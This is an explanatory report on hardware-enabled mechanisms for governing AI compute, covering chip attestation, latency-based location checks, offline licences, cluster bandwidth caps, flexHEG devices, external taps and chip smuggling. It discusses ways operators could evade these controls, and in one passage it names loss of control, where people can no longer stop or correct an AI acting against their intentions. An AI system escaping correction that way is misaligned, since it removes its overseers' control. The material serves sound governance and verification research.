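# Hardware-enabled mechanisms for AI governance: their use in coordination, beside and beyond temporary limits on computing power

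## AI chips, computing power and governing through hardware

Hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) are features of AI chips, or devices attached to the chips, that report or restrict where a chip is and what it computes. Proponents hope to use them to enforce export controls and, more ambitiously, to let rival companies or states make agreements about AI and confirm that the other side is keeping them. Simple versions are already common. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, gives the example of the iPhone, which has a security component that blocks unauthorised applications. Versions that could settle a dispute between states would have to be much stronger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), by the computer scientist Samar Ansari, concludes that international proposals depend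 on technical mechanisms that nobody has yet built to the necessary standard.

### Chips, clusters and FLOP

An AI chip (or accelerator) is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The best known is Nvidia's H100. It is no longer the newest, and by January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, still counts all AI chips in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform each second, divided by the H100's peak. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These values are based on the chips' specifications, and actual performance varies with the task.

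Developers link thousands of chips into a cluster that works as a single system. Training, in which a model learns from data, takes an enormous burst of computing power, or compute. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Developers need chips for both. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training. Anyone who wants to limit training alone therefore has to find out which work a given chip is doing.

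The size of a training run is a total: the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication, that went into it. The speed of a cluster is a rate, in operations per second. Divide the total by the rate and you get the time the run takes. Former US rules make a convenient example. Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, obliged developers to report any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, recount. It also covered cloud providers with clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of exactly that speed would reach the reporting line in

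10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which the same cluster would reach in about 28 hours. (Both times assume that every chip runs at full speed throughout. Real runs take longer.)

The US government revoked its order in January 2025. Ansari points out that while both sets of rules were in force, the authorities relied on the developers' own figures. Neither government had an independent technical way to check that a reported total was right, or that a developer had reported all its runs. HEMs are largely an attempt to provide such a check.

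### Why chips are easier to govern than software

An AI system needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, and once someone has published them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects. While one party uses a chip's capacity, another cannot, and whoever holds the chip can deny others access, as a last resort by unplugging it. Chips also have a known speed and memory and, as the same paper notes, can be counted.

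Large collections of chips are also hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling. According to OpenAI's disclosures, its computing fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compares the latter figure to the consumption of roughly 1.5 million American homes.

The best reason for optimism is probably that the supply chain is still narrow, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. If a handful of governments agreed to require some feature in every new high-end chip, they would have to supervise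 very few factories.

Chip design is a little less concentrated. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, such as the H100, at over 90%. But Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei also design AI chips, and Epoch AI has to count all four along with Nvidia to cover the large majority of the world's AI compute. A mechanism that only Nvidia adopted would miss a good deal of that compute, including the chips that a Chinese government would most naturally fall back on.

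Counts that start from public documents can identify the owners of most frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, since Epoch AI elsewhere gives total sales to the end of 2025 as roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown holders. That is a good result for market statistics but leaves a large gap for a treaty, since 4.5 million is more than twice the roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents held at the end of 2025 by OpenAI, which probably used more compute than any other developer.

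The companies that own AI chips are also not always the ones whose conduct matters. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent what they use. So an agreement between AI developers would need the cooperation of cloud companies, some of which run competing AI labs.

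Even a complete count of chips does not show what the chips compute. Sastry and colleagues note that someone who has found a data centre still cannot tell which models are inside it, or whether its machines are doing AI work at all. The operator has to report this, and outsiders need some reason to believe the report.

### Tracking, verification and enforcement

Compute tracking means keeping a record of who holds which AI chips and where. The standard example is an international registry. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to it, and auditors would check the entries. The registry needs no special hardware, although chips that can report their own location make it harder to file false entries. Its obvious weakness is that it misses chips that nobody reports; the University of Cambridge's *Aim policies at ‘hardware’ to ensure AI safety, say experts* mentions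 the possibility of a black market in "ghost chips".

Verification gives others evidence that a party has kept a rule, but does not physically prevent a breach. If a developer promised to keep a training run below 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, a protected part of the chip could count the operations and issue a cryptographically signed total. Such a signed statement about a chip's identity, software or work is called an attestation. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes producing attestations inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of the processor designed so that the chip's user cannot falsify the result. The other party would learn the total without seeing the developer's code or data.

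Enforcement on the chip means that the hardware will not run what a rule forbids. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes one example, offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless it has an up-to-date licence from a regulator. The regulator can therefore disable the chip by declining to renew its licence.

Verification and enforcement fail in different ways. Under verification, a determined party can still cheat and get the compute it wanted, but the others will find out and must decide how to respond. On-chip enforcement can prevent the breach, but it requires someone to issue licences, and whoever does so can also switch off a chip whose owner has done nothing wrong. A government might therefore accept metering on its chips even if it would never let a rival have the power to switch them off.

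Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms and found that cloud companies' billing records and site electricity meters are usable now, at least for coarse monitoring. The mechanisms that a treaty between states would need most, such as secure counting on the chip and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, were the least mature.

### A rule and a means of keeping it

Limits on AI development and governance through hardware are different kinds of thing, though people often discuss them as one proposal. A temporary compute limit is a rule under which the parties pause, cap or redirect the computing power used to develop AI for a set time. A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a means of checking or enforcing a rule, which could be a compute limit or one of many others. Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar distinction when they divide an international AI agreement into the rules, the institution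 that applies them and settles disputes, and the technical mechanisms that check compliance.

A limit on computing power does not depend on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs). Signatories to a rule such as "no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP for the next two years" could check it with a secure counter in every chip. Without changing any chips, they could also station inspectors in data centres, install sealed cameras there, meter the electricity and rerun samples of the declared work on other machines. Of the eight detailed proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven included on-site inspectors and four included on-chip verification.

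The counter could serve the two-year cap, but it could equally support a permanent duty to report large runs, a condition in an export licence, or a private agreement between two companies to limit the share of their compute they use for training. It remains in the chip after the cap expires. It can also sit unused, which O'Gara and colleagues see as the attraction. Because chips take years to redesign, they argue, engineers should prepare tools that governments may later choose to use.

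The choice of rules is not fully independent of the hardware used to enforce them. CNAS argued that a trustworthy way to verify promises would allow agreements that parties could not otherwise make, so installing the hardware changes which rules are worth proposing. But an off-switch that governments accepted for one purpose could also be used for purposes they never discussed.

How long anyone would want such hardware depends partly on what AI systems turn out to be like. An aligned system here means one that reliably does what its developer or operator intends, whether or not that intention is good. If two hostile states each had an aligned system that planned cyber-operations, each system would endanger the rival state because it did exactly what its operators wanted.

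O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three dangers: misuse by malicious people, weaponisation by states, and loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system that acts against their intentions. Alignment mainly addresses loss of control. It may not fully prevent it, because O'Gara and colleagues also include cases in which people voluntarily hand decisions over to AI to keep up with economic or military competitors.

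### Where the idea came from

The idea that controlling computing hardware could shape AI goes back at least to 2018. It became a practical question in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rules were hard to enforce because once a chip had left the country, officials had no reliable way to know who had it. A year later, the Commerce Department requested proposals for technical features that would limit the training of large models on exported chips.

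CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024, introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms". It outlined a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre chip, which would block the chip unless its software and, where required, its licence were up to date. The main near-term use was to be export control, with international agreements as a later application. The idea therefore began largely as a way for one country to police how others used its products, which is different from upholding an agreement between equals. CNAS thought leading firms could do the technical work in 18 months to four years, but said the system would still need a record of who owned the chips and some physical inspections.

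A broader report by Sastry and colleagues followed in February 2024, from a group led by three University of Cambridge institutes together with OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Besides a chip registry and limits on how many chips can be linked together, it discussed a "start switch" for risky training runs that would work only if several parties consented, as with some nuclear weapons. Sastry and colleagues called their suggestions exploratory and disagreed among themselves about which were desirable.

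According to Ansari, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, observed in a 2024 analysis that H100 chips already contain counters for operations, traffic between chips and power use. They suggested that engineers could adapt these counters, with a licence setting the maximum. Ansari considers this the cheapest route but the weakest against someone determined to cheat, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and software can access them. As of April 2026, he still classed secure on-chip metering as a matter for research and development.

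Views differ on what such hardware would be for. Some want it to enforce a temporary limit on computing power. Ansari describes one such proposal, the "Global Compute Pause Button", which includes chip registries, licences and caps on FLOP. Others want a lasting basis for agreements. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) with programmable rules, which the parties could update as new coordination problems arose, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Still others hold that human inspectors and more openness about what each side is building would be enough, without any new features in the chips. One objection to all plans to use such hardware between rivals is that neither side could trust it. A precedent for this concern is the Clipper chip, a security device from the US National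 Security Agency that, according to CNAS, had a built-in back door to its users' private data.

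## How the mechanisms work

### Statements that a chip signs

Most hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) depend on a chip's ability to sign messages in a way nobody else can imitate. A security module inside the chip holds two matching numbers, a private key and a public key. The module signs messages with the private key, which never leaves it. The public key lets anyone check that a signature came from that module, but it cannot be used to create signatures.

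O'Gara and colleagues describe how attestation builds on this. The verifier, such as a regulator or the other party to an agreement, first obtains the chip's public key. The chip then records the relevant facts, such as which firmware it has loaded or how many clock cycles it has run, inside its trusted execution environment. The security module signs the record, and the verifier checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed even one digit of the record.

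Much of this equipment already exists. Nvidia burns a key into each H100 at the factory, according to Ansari, and the chip has secure boot, which lets it start only with firmware that Nvidia has signed. A related feature, confidential computing, can protect secrets on both sides of a test. Each party encrypts its material so that only an agreed program on particular hardware can read it. A developer can then supply a model and a tester can supply the questions without either seeing the other's material. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

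Scale is a problem for confidential computing. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reported that Nvidia's early version worked only within a single server, while frontier training runs use many thousands of chips. Ansari still describes wider support as something Nvidia has promised for a later generation, but his source dates from 2024, so this may have changed.

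A valid attestation shows that a particular chip reported a particular fact, but not that the owner handed over every attestation. A company with 10,000 chips could submit perfect records from 8,000 and leave out the rest. Baker and colleagues think secure boot might close this gap inside a known data centre, if the chips will start only firmware that always writes a record. Finding an undeclared data centre would still require other methods. Attestation also prevents nothing by itself, and if someone extracts a chip's private key, they can use any computer to sign false statements in the chip's name.

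### Location from signal delay

To check where a chip is, a landmark server in a known location sends it a challenge, typically a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Because the number is new each time, the chip's owner cannot prepare the reply in advance.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel out and back, so

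greatest possible distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond.

A round trip of 5 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 500 km of the server. The chip is probably much closer, since cables do not run straight and the equipment along the way adds delays. Suppose a buyer declares that a chip is in Singapore and then ships it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. The signal needs 13 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip cannot answer a Singapore server in under about 26 milliseconds, however good the connection.

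A chip's owner can delay its reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near, while a slow one proves very little. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a data centre in Singapore with a congested line. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume a chip is in a forbidden location whenever the measurements cannot rule that out. This is sensible against smugglers, but honest owners with poor connections would have to prove where their chips are in some other way.

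The limit of 200 km per millisecond applies to glass fibre. Radio signals in air or space travel at about 300 km per millisecond, and O'Gara and colleagues list satellite links and private cables among the ways to make a chip look closer than it is. If someone could build a perfectly straight radio link from Shenzhen to Singapore, the minimum reply time would fall from 26 milliseconds to about 17. A cautious verifier would therefore draw a circle with a radius of 750 km for a 5-millisecond reply, instead of 500 km, though Shenzhen is far outside both circles.

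One server can only place the chip within a circle, but with several, the verifier can look for the region where all the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test with 167 landmarks from RIPE, a European internet registry that runs a measurement network. The method placed an older Nvidia chip, the V100, within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 false locations tested. It placed a newer B200 within 44 km. The difference came largely from the number of landmarks nearby. An accuracy of 270 km is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen but would not help much with a data centre close to a border.

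Timing alone also fails against a relay, in which a computer near the landmark replies on behalf of a distant chip. The signature is meant to prevent this, because if only the real chip can sign, the relay has to fetch the signature from Shenzhen, which brings back the 26-millisecond delay. The scheme is then only as secure as the protection of the key, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the main security issue. For rented chips without a usable attestation feature, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* proposes replacing the key with a pattern of small timing differences between the chip's processing units, which the relay cannot reproduce.

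Location checks are probably the closest of the chip-based mechanisms to being ready. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) includes the checks among measures that the US government could introduce within about a year. It adds that they reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, waiting to be installed. The checks also cannot show who is using a chip or for what, so a chip could be where its owner promised while a forbidden customer rents it over the internet.

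### Licences that run out

In offline licensing, a meter inside the chip counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops until its operator loads a new licence. In one version, which Ansari takes from a RAND report, an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells extra processor features in a similar way, under the name Intel On Demand.

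The licence is a short file with the regulator's signature. O'Gara and colleagues explain its contents by the ways in which an operator might cheat:

- An operator could write a false licence. The chip therefore stores the regulator's public key in memory that nobody can change, and rejects any licence whose signature does not match.
- An operator could load the same licence twice. Each licence therefore carries a number, and the chip accepts only numbers higher than the last one it used.
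- An operator could copy one licence to a thousand chips. Each licence therefore names the single chip for which it is valid.

The chip needs no internet connection (hence "offline") because the operator can receive the file by any route, including on a memory stick. This matters to developers who keep their most valuable systems off the internet.

It is less obvious what the meter should count. Clock cycles are easy to count and roughly track the amount of computation, but a licence for a set number of cycles has no expiry date. Petrie and Aarne point out that an operator could leave chips idle, save the allowance and use it after the regulator has stopped issuing licences. They suggest usage reports as a partial remedy. Short licences limit the problem but mean more work for everyone, since a large operator might have to renew hundreds of thousands of them.

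An owner might also try to remove the meter from the circuit. James Petrie has proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling an essential function and checking the licence independently. According to Ansari, a block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against attackers who read secrets from a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

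Licensing can prevent a chip from running without permission, which neither attestation nor a location check can do. But the same licence would cover a weather forecast or a prohibited training run, so the regulator needs other evidence of how the chip has been used before renewing the licence.

Baker and colleagues describe a milder variant that might suit states that dislike a foreign off-switch. The chips' owner would issue its own licences from a few known machines, and the verifier would monitor everything those machines sent. The verifier would learn how many chips were running but could not stop them.

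### Limits on linking chips

A third way to restrict training is to limit how fast chips can exchange data with each other, while leaving each chip free to run. Training one model on many chips requires a great deal of communication. Each chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips must then combine these changes, or gradients, before they continue. Running a finished model for customers requires much less communication, since it mostly means sending text in and out.

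The difference in volume is enormous. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and two bytes for each gradient value. One full exchange comes to 200 gigabytes. Over the H100's fast links, which carry 900 gigabytes per second, it takes roughly 0.2 seconds. At 1 gigabyte per second, a limit that Ansari traces to a request for comment from the US Commerce Department, it takes 200 seconds. Meanwhile, ten thousand customers who each receive 50 words per second need only about 2.5 megabytes per second between them. (These are round numbers for illustration. Real systems compress and divide the traffic in various ways.)

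O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer assembles a group of chips, or pod, that can communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips and think this could likely be done with minor changes to existing technology, if inspectors have physical access. The "adjustable cap" design has no permanent groups. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of any chip that tries to connect, and accepts only as many connections as its current cap allows. A regulator can raise or lower the cap. Fixed sets are simpler but awkward to maintain, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and someone has to replace them.

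Encryption could enforce either design. If each chip encrypts everything it sends, only chips with the right key can use the data, and whoever hands out the keys decides which chips can work together. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the H100's fast links would take computation equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity. Dedicated circuits could do this work.

A serious weakness of bandwidth limits is that cheats can train with less communication. Ansari mentions INTELLECT-1, a model trained on machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. An exchange lasting 200 seconds would take up less than a tenth of that interval. Start-ups have so far used such methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with frontier models. If they can, bandwidth limits would do very little to stop cheats.

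An owner may also need to tamper with fewer chips to get around a cluster limit than to cheat on licensing, which requires tampering with every chip it wants to use. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few compromised devices may be enough if they serve as a bridge, carrying averaged gradients from one pod to the next.

### Measuring the work

Many proposed rules concern the work a chip does, and O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail in checking it. The simplest is compute accounting, a signed total of the chip's operations. Workload classification aims to identify the kind of work the chip is doing. Detailed verification would establish facts about a model or its data, for instance that a developer ran a required safety test or left out a dangerous dataset.

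The count is not enough, because a developer can give the correct total while lying about how the computing power was used. Petrie and Aarne imagine a company that says it uses 80% of a data centre for inference and 20% for training, when the whole data centre is working on one training run.

Frontier training leaves a recognisable pattern of many accelerators running together, steadily and near full capacity, with characteristic traffic between them. Ansari reports that software trained to recognise such signs identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But the operators in that data had no reason to disguise their activity, and he found no systematic test against operators who did. An operator trying to avoid detection could add unnecessary calculations to blur the pattern, or divide the work among several cloud companies. RAND calculates that the 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP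 used to train BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, could have appeared as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP.

For detailed verification, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on software that creates a signed record of the code and data used to train a model. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. This gives good evidence of how a developer made that model, but the developer can still train another with different software and keep no record.

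### The flexHEG design

A flexHEG would combine the functions described so far in one device. Petrie and Aarne worked out the engineering in a study for ARIA, a British government research funder. The device has two main parts. A guarantee processor, a small and relatively simple computer, monitors the AI chip and checks its work against a ruleset. A secure enclosure around the processor and the chip either shows signs of any break-in or, in a stronger version, disables the chip when it detects one.

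Petrie and Aarne prefer to place the guarantee processor, or a component it controls, directly on the path by which data enters and leaves the chip, rather than have the processor merely observe. They call the component on this path an interlock. Because all the data has to pass through it, the interlock can measure, encrypt and cut off the traffic. It also allows the AI chip to remain a black box, so the other party does not have to trust the chip's internal workings or learn its designer's trade secrets.

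At the start of a job, the developer declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips on its list, or requests approval for them from an outside authority, and creates a temporary key for encrypting its traffic. It sends this key only to the approved chips. The size and shape of the cluster are then known, because chips not on the list cannot read the data.

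The devices can then count the FLOP that went into a model, even when the work moves back and forth between chips. A simple running total would count some operations twice. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more, B returns its result with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations. Petrie and Aarne propose that each device keep a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced its data, and attach the whole list to whatever it sends. The receiving device copies any entries it lacks and, where both have one, keeps the higher number. In the example, A ends up with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a cluster of a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with normal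 training traffic.

The count has an obvious loophole. A developer could stop just below the limit, save the half-trained model, and load it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary outside data. To prevent this, the device could accept large amounts of data only if an auditor had confirmed their origin, or only after a long delay. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a delay of three months. Reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs in sequence and, by their count, at least 30 months. (Strictly, ten runs need only nine waits, or 27 months, but the point stands.)

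More ambitious rules require the device to identify what is being calculated. Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer's software declare each operation as it happens, such as multiplying two particular blocks of numbers. The guarantee processor would recalculate a random portion and compare the results. It could then use the verified sequence of operations to determine whether the chips were training a model, and perhaps whether they were using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. All this could happen inside the device, which would report to the outside only whether the work complied. Petrie and Aarne consider this the most valuable research still to do, and say it needs significant work before it can be deployed. They estimate that creating the language of declarations and the checks on it would take about 20 person-years.

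The flexibility comes from signed updates. A phone accepts new system software if the manufacturer has signed it. A flexHEG device would accept a new ruleset only if a set number of parties had signed it, for instance any three of five governments. A major change could need more signatures than a small adjustment to a threshold, and an update could change who has to sign the next one.

An owner who disliked a new ruleset could decline to install it. If the device only produces evidence, refusing does little harm, because each statement includes the version of the rules it refers to. To make an update compulsory, the parties would have to combine it with licensing and issue new licences only for the current version. If licences lasted three months, an owner could delay the update by at most three months.

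A completed flexHEG system could prove more than the other mechanisms and also prevent breaches, but it would provide no information about chips without the device. It could apply only rules that someone has expressed in terms of operations, data and connections, such as "no more than 10²⁶ FLOP", which excludes a rule like "no dangerous models".

### Checking from outside the chip

Baker and colleagues see a basic difficulty with all features inside an AI chip, because the same chip does the work and produces the evidence about it. Customers want a fast chip as soon as possible, and careful security slows down both the chip and its release. If researchers later find a flaw in the hardware, the manufacturer usually cannot repair it. Baker and colleagues therefore describe separate devices that observe the chips from outside, which engineers can design purely for security and fit to existing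 chips.

A network tap is a device that reads data as it passes between parts of a cluster. Checking a declared workload with taps would go roughly as follows:

1. Both sides examine the design of the tap and inspect samples of the finished devices, so that neither has to worry about hidden functions.
2. The developer declares what the cluster is running.
3. The taps record a random sample of the data that passes between server racks, between servers or, ideally, between individual chips.
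4. Trusted computers compare the sample with the traffic that the declared work should produce. A discrepancy may mean that the declaration is false or that the cluster is doing something else as well.

A tap reveals more the closer it is to the chip, but close placement is hard because the parts that connect neighbouring chips are proprietary and sometimes built into the same package as the chips, so someone would have to redesign them. A tap further out is easier to install but misses data that stays within a server. The tap also has to be able to read the data, so if the cluster encrypts its traffic, which is good practice against theft, the developer has to share the key with the tap. The interlock in a flexHEG avoids this problem because it does the encrypting itself. Baker and colleagues regard flexHEGs as closely related to taps.

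A more direct check is to do some of the work again. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model and commits to it by publishing a hash, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the snapshot. The verifier later picks a random stretch between two snapshots. It loads the earlier one, runs the declared code on the declared data, and sees whether it arrives at approximately the later one. (An exact match is unlikely, because the order in which chips carry out operations can slightly change the result.)

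Random selection means that the verifier can repeat only a small part of the work and still have a good chance of catching a cheat. If 1% of the stretches are false and the verifier checks 300 of them, the chance that it finds at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This assumes that a false stretch always fails the test. But Baker and colleagues warn that a developer who hasn't done the training may still be able to construct snapshots that pass. They list tests for such forgeries among the open research problems.

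The verifier also needs somewhere to repeat the work. The developer will not hand its model to a rival, which in turn will not trust a computer that the developer controls. Baker and colleagues propose a shared "trusted cluster" in which the verifier supplies and operates the machines, while the developer guards the building and controls what information leaves it. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

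A verifier can confirm a developer's declared work by rerunning it, but needs other methods to find undeclared work. It can use sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips draw, estimate from the readings how much computing took place, and subtract the work it has confirmed. The estimate is imprecise, and the same percentage error matters more in a larger fleet. If the verifier can account for 95% of the computing done by a million H100s, the missing 5% is equivalent to 50,000 chips, which at full speed perform about 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. They could complete a secret run of 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. In a fleet of 10,000 chips, the missing 5% would need more than three years for the same run. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend these methods for situations in which a small undeclared fraction would not matter much, and expect such situations to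 become rarer as the number of chips grows and algorithms improve.

### How close they are to use

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy sorts 20 mechanisms into four grades of readiness. Some appear in more than one grade because they have an easy version and a harder one.

| Grade | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or finished systems exist | Cloud billing records; coarse power monitoring; workload classification with cooperative operators; physical inspection |
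| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software; chip registries; attestation with existing commercial features; limits on cluster size set outside the chip |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Secure FLOP counting on the chip; proof of how a developer trained a model; flexHEGs; hardware licences and off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | Bandwidth limits built into the chip; training that starts only when several parties sign |

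Ansari considers six mechanisms essential for a treaty among many states. Four are still in research: secure FLOP counting, proof of training, flexHEGs and hardware off-switches. The other two are physical inspection, which is available now, and control of the chip supply chain, parts of which already exist. Because the four hardware mechanisms are not ready, states that wanted a treaty today would have to rely on inspectors and supply-chain controls.

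The grades are one author's judgement of published work. Where his sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious rating, and he acknowledges that chip companies or intelligence agencies may have progressed further in secret. The grades measure readiness rather than usefulness. Cloud billing records, for example, score well because they already exist, but they would help little against a government that owned the cloud company.

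Estimates of the time needed vary mainly with how deeply the mechanism is built into the chip. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of a flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne allow two to four years for deployment if a firmware update or an added component is enough. If manufacturers have to build the hardware into new chips, Petrie and Aarne expect it to take one to four years to reach all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop mattering for frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work.

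The Center for a New American Security estimated that development alone would take 18 months to four years. Ansari notes that it allowed another four years for the new chips to become sufficiently widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. He fears this may be too slow. Requiring a feature in every advanced chip is practical only while a few factories make them, and he thinks this advantage could disappear as early as 2032, or perhaps last until 2036. Those dates are rough guesses about Chinese manufacturing and distributed training, but the case for starting soon does not depend on them being exact.

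All the estimates assume a well-funded project and cooperation from chip companies. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. They mention an early prototype that measures a chip's power use. But as of April 2026, according to Ansari, nobody had fabricated the full design or tested it against physical attack, so the 2027 target now looks very unlikely.

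### Chips already sold

Every year without the new features adds to the number of chips that lack them. One response is to wait for older chips to lose their importance, which Petrie and Aarne say would take 2.7 to 3.9 years. Their figure comes from an analysis by Epoch AI, which found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. At that rate, today's chips would make up only a sixteenth of the total after 40 months.

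However, waiting for old, unmonitored chips to become a small share of all AI chips works only while the total keeps growing. Petrie and Aarne's reasoning implies that slowing chip production under an agreement would keep the old chips important for longer. If production stopped, their share would not fall at all. Better algorithms add to the problem because they could let the same chips train more capable models each year. Waiting is therefore least suitable for the agreements that would restrict computing power most.

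Firmware updates could add some of the missing features. The H100 already has a protected key and secure boot, and an update could make it check for a licence or answer location challenges. Only the manufacturer can sign such an update, and the owner has to install it, so a chip that a smuggler has already bought will keep running its old firmware.

Engineers could also add hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest either a device in a spare expansion slot or a replacement for the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. They favour the network card because data between servers has to pass through it and third parties can manufacture it without waiting for Nvidia. Added parts are easier to disconnect than built-in ones, so they would need an enclosure around the server. External sensors are simpler still, but precise monitoring might require making and installing millions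 of them, one for each chip. Using one per server rack would be much cheaper but much less accurate.

The most drastic option is to replace older chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips, about as many data-centre processors as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Governments might prefer to move the older chips into a limited number of monitored buildings, or to allow their use only for inference behind a slow connection.

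All these measures need the owner's cooperation, or at least knowledge of where the chips are. Firmware updates and network taps won't help against someone who has hidden a few thousand H100s and never connects them to the internet. The verifier would have to find the chips through sales records, inspections, informants or intelligence.

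## Chip tracking in practice: US export controls in 2025 and 2026

Most of the mechanisms described so far are designs or prototypes, but chip tracking is already in use. To try to stop smuggling, Nvidia now demands it of some foreign customers, and Congress is close to requiring some form of it for every advanced AI chip exported from the United States.

### How chips reach China

A smuggling operation usually begins when a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country legally buys and imports chips. The company then relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, as the researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Nvidia may never have dealt with the smuggler. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December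 2026 that the chips get out through "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

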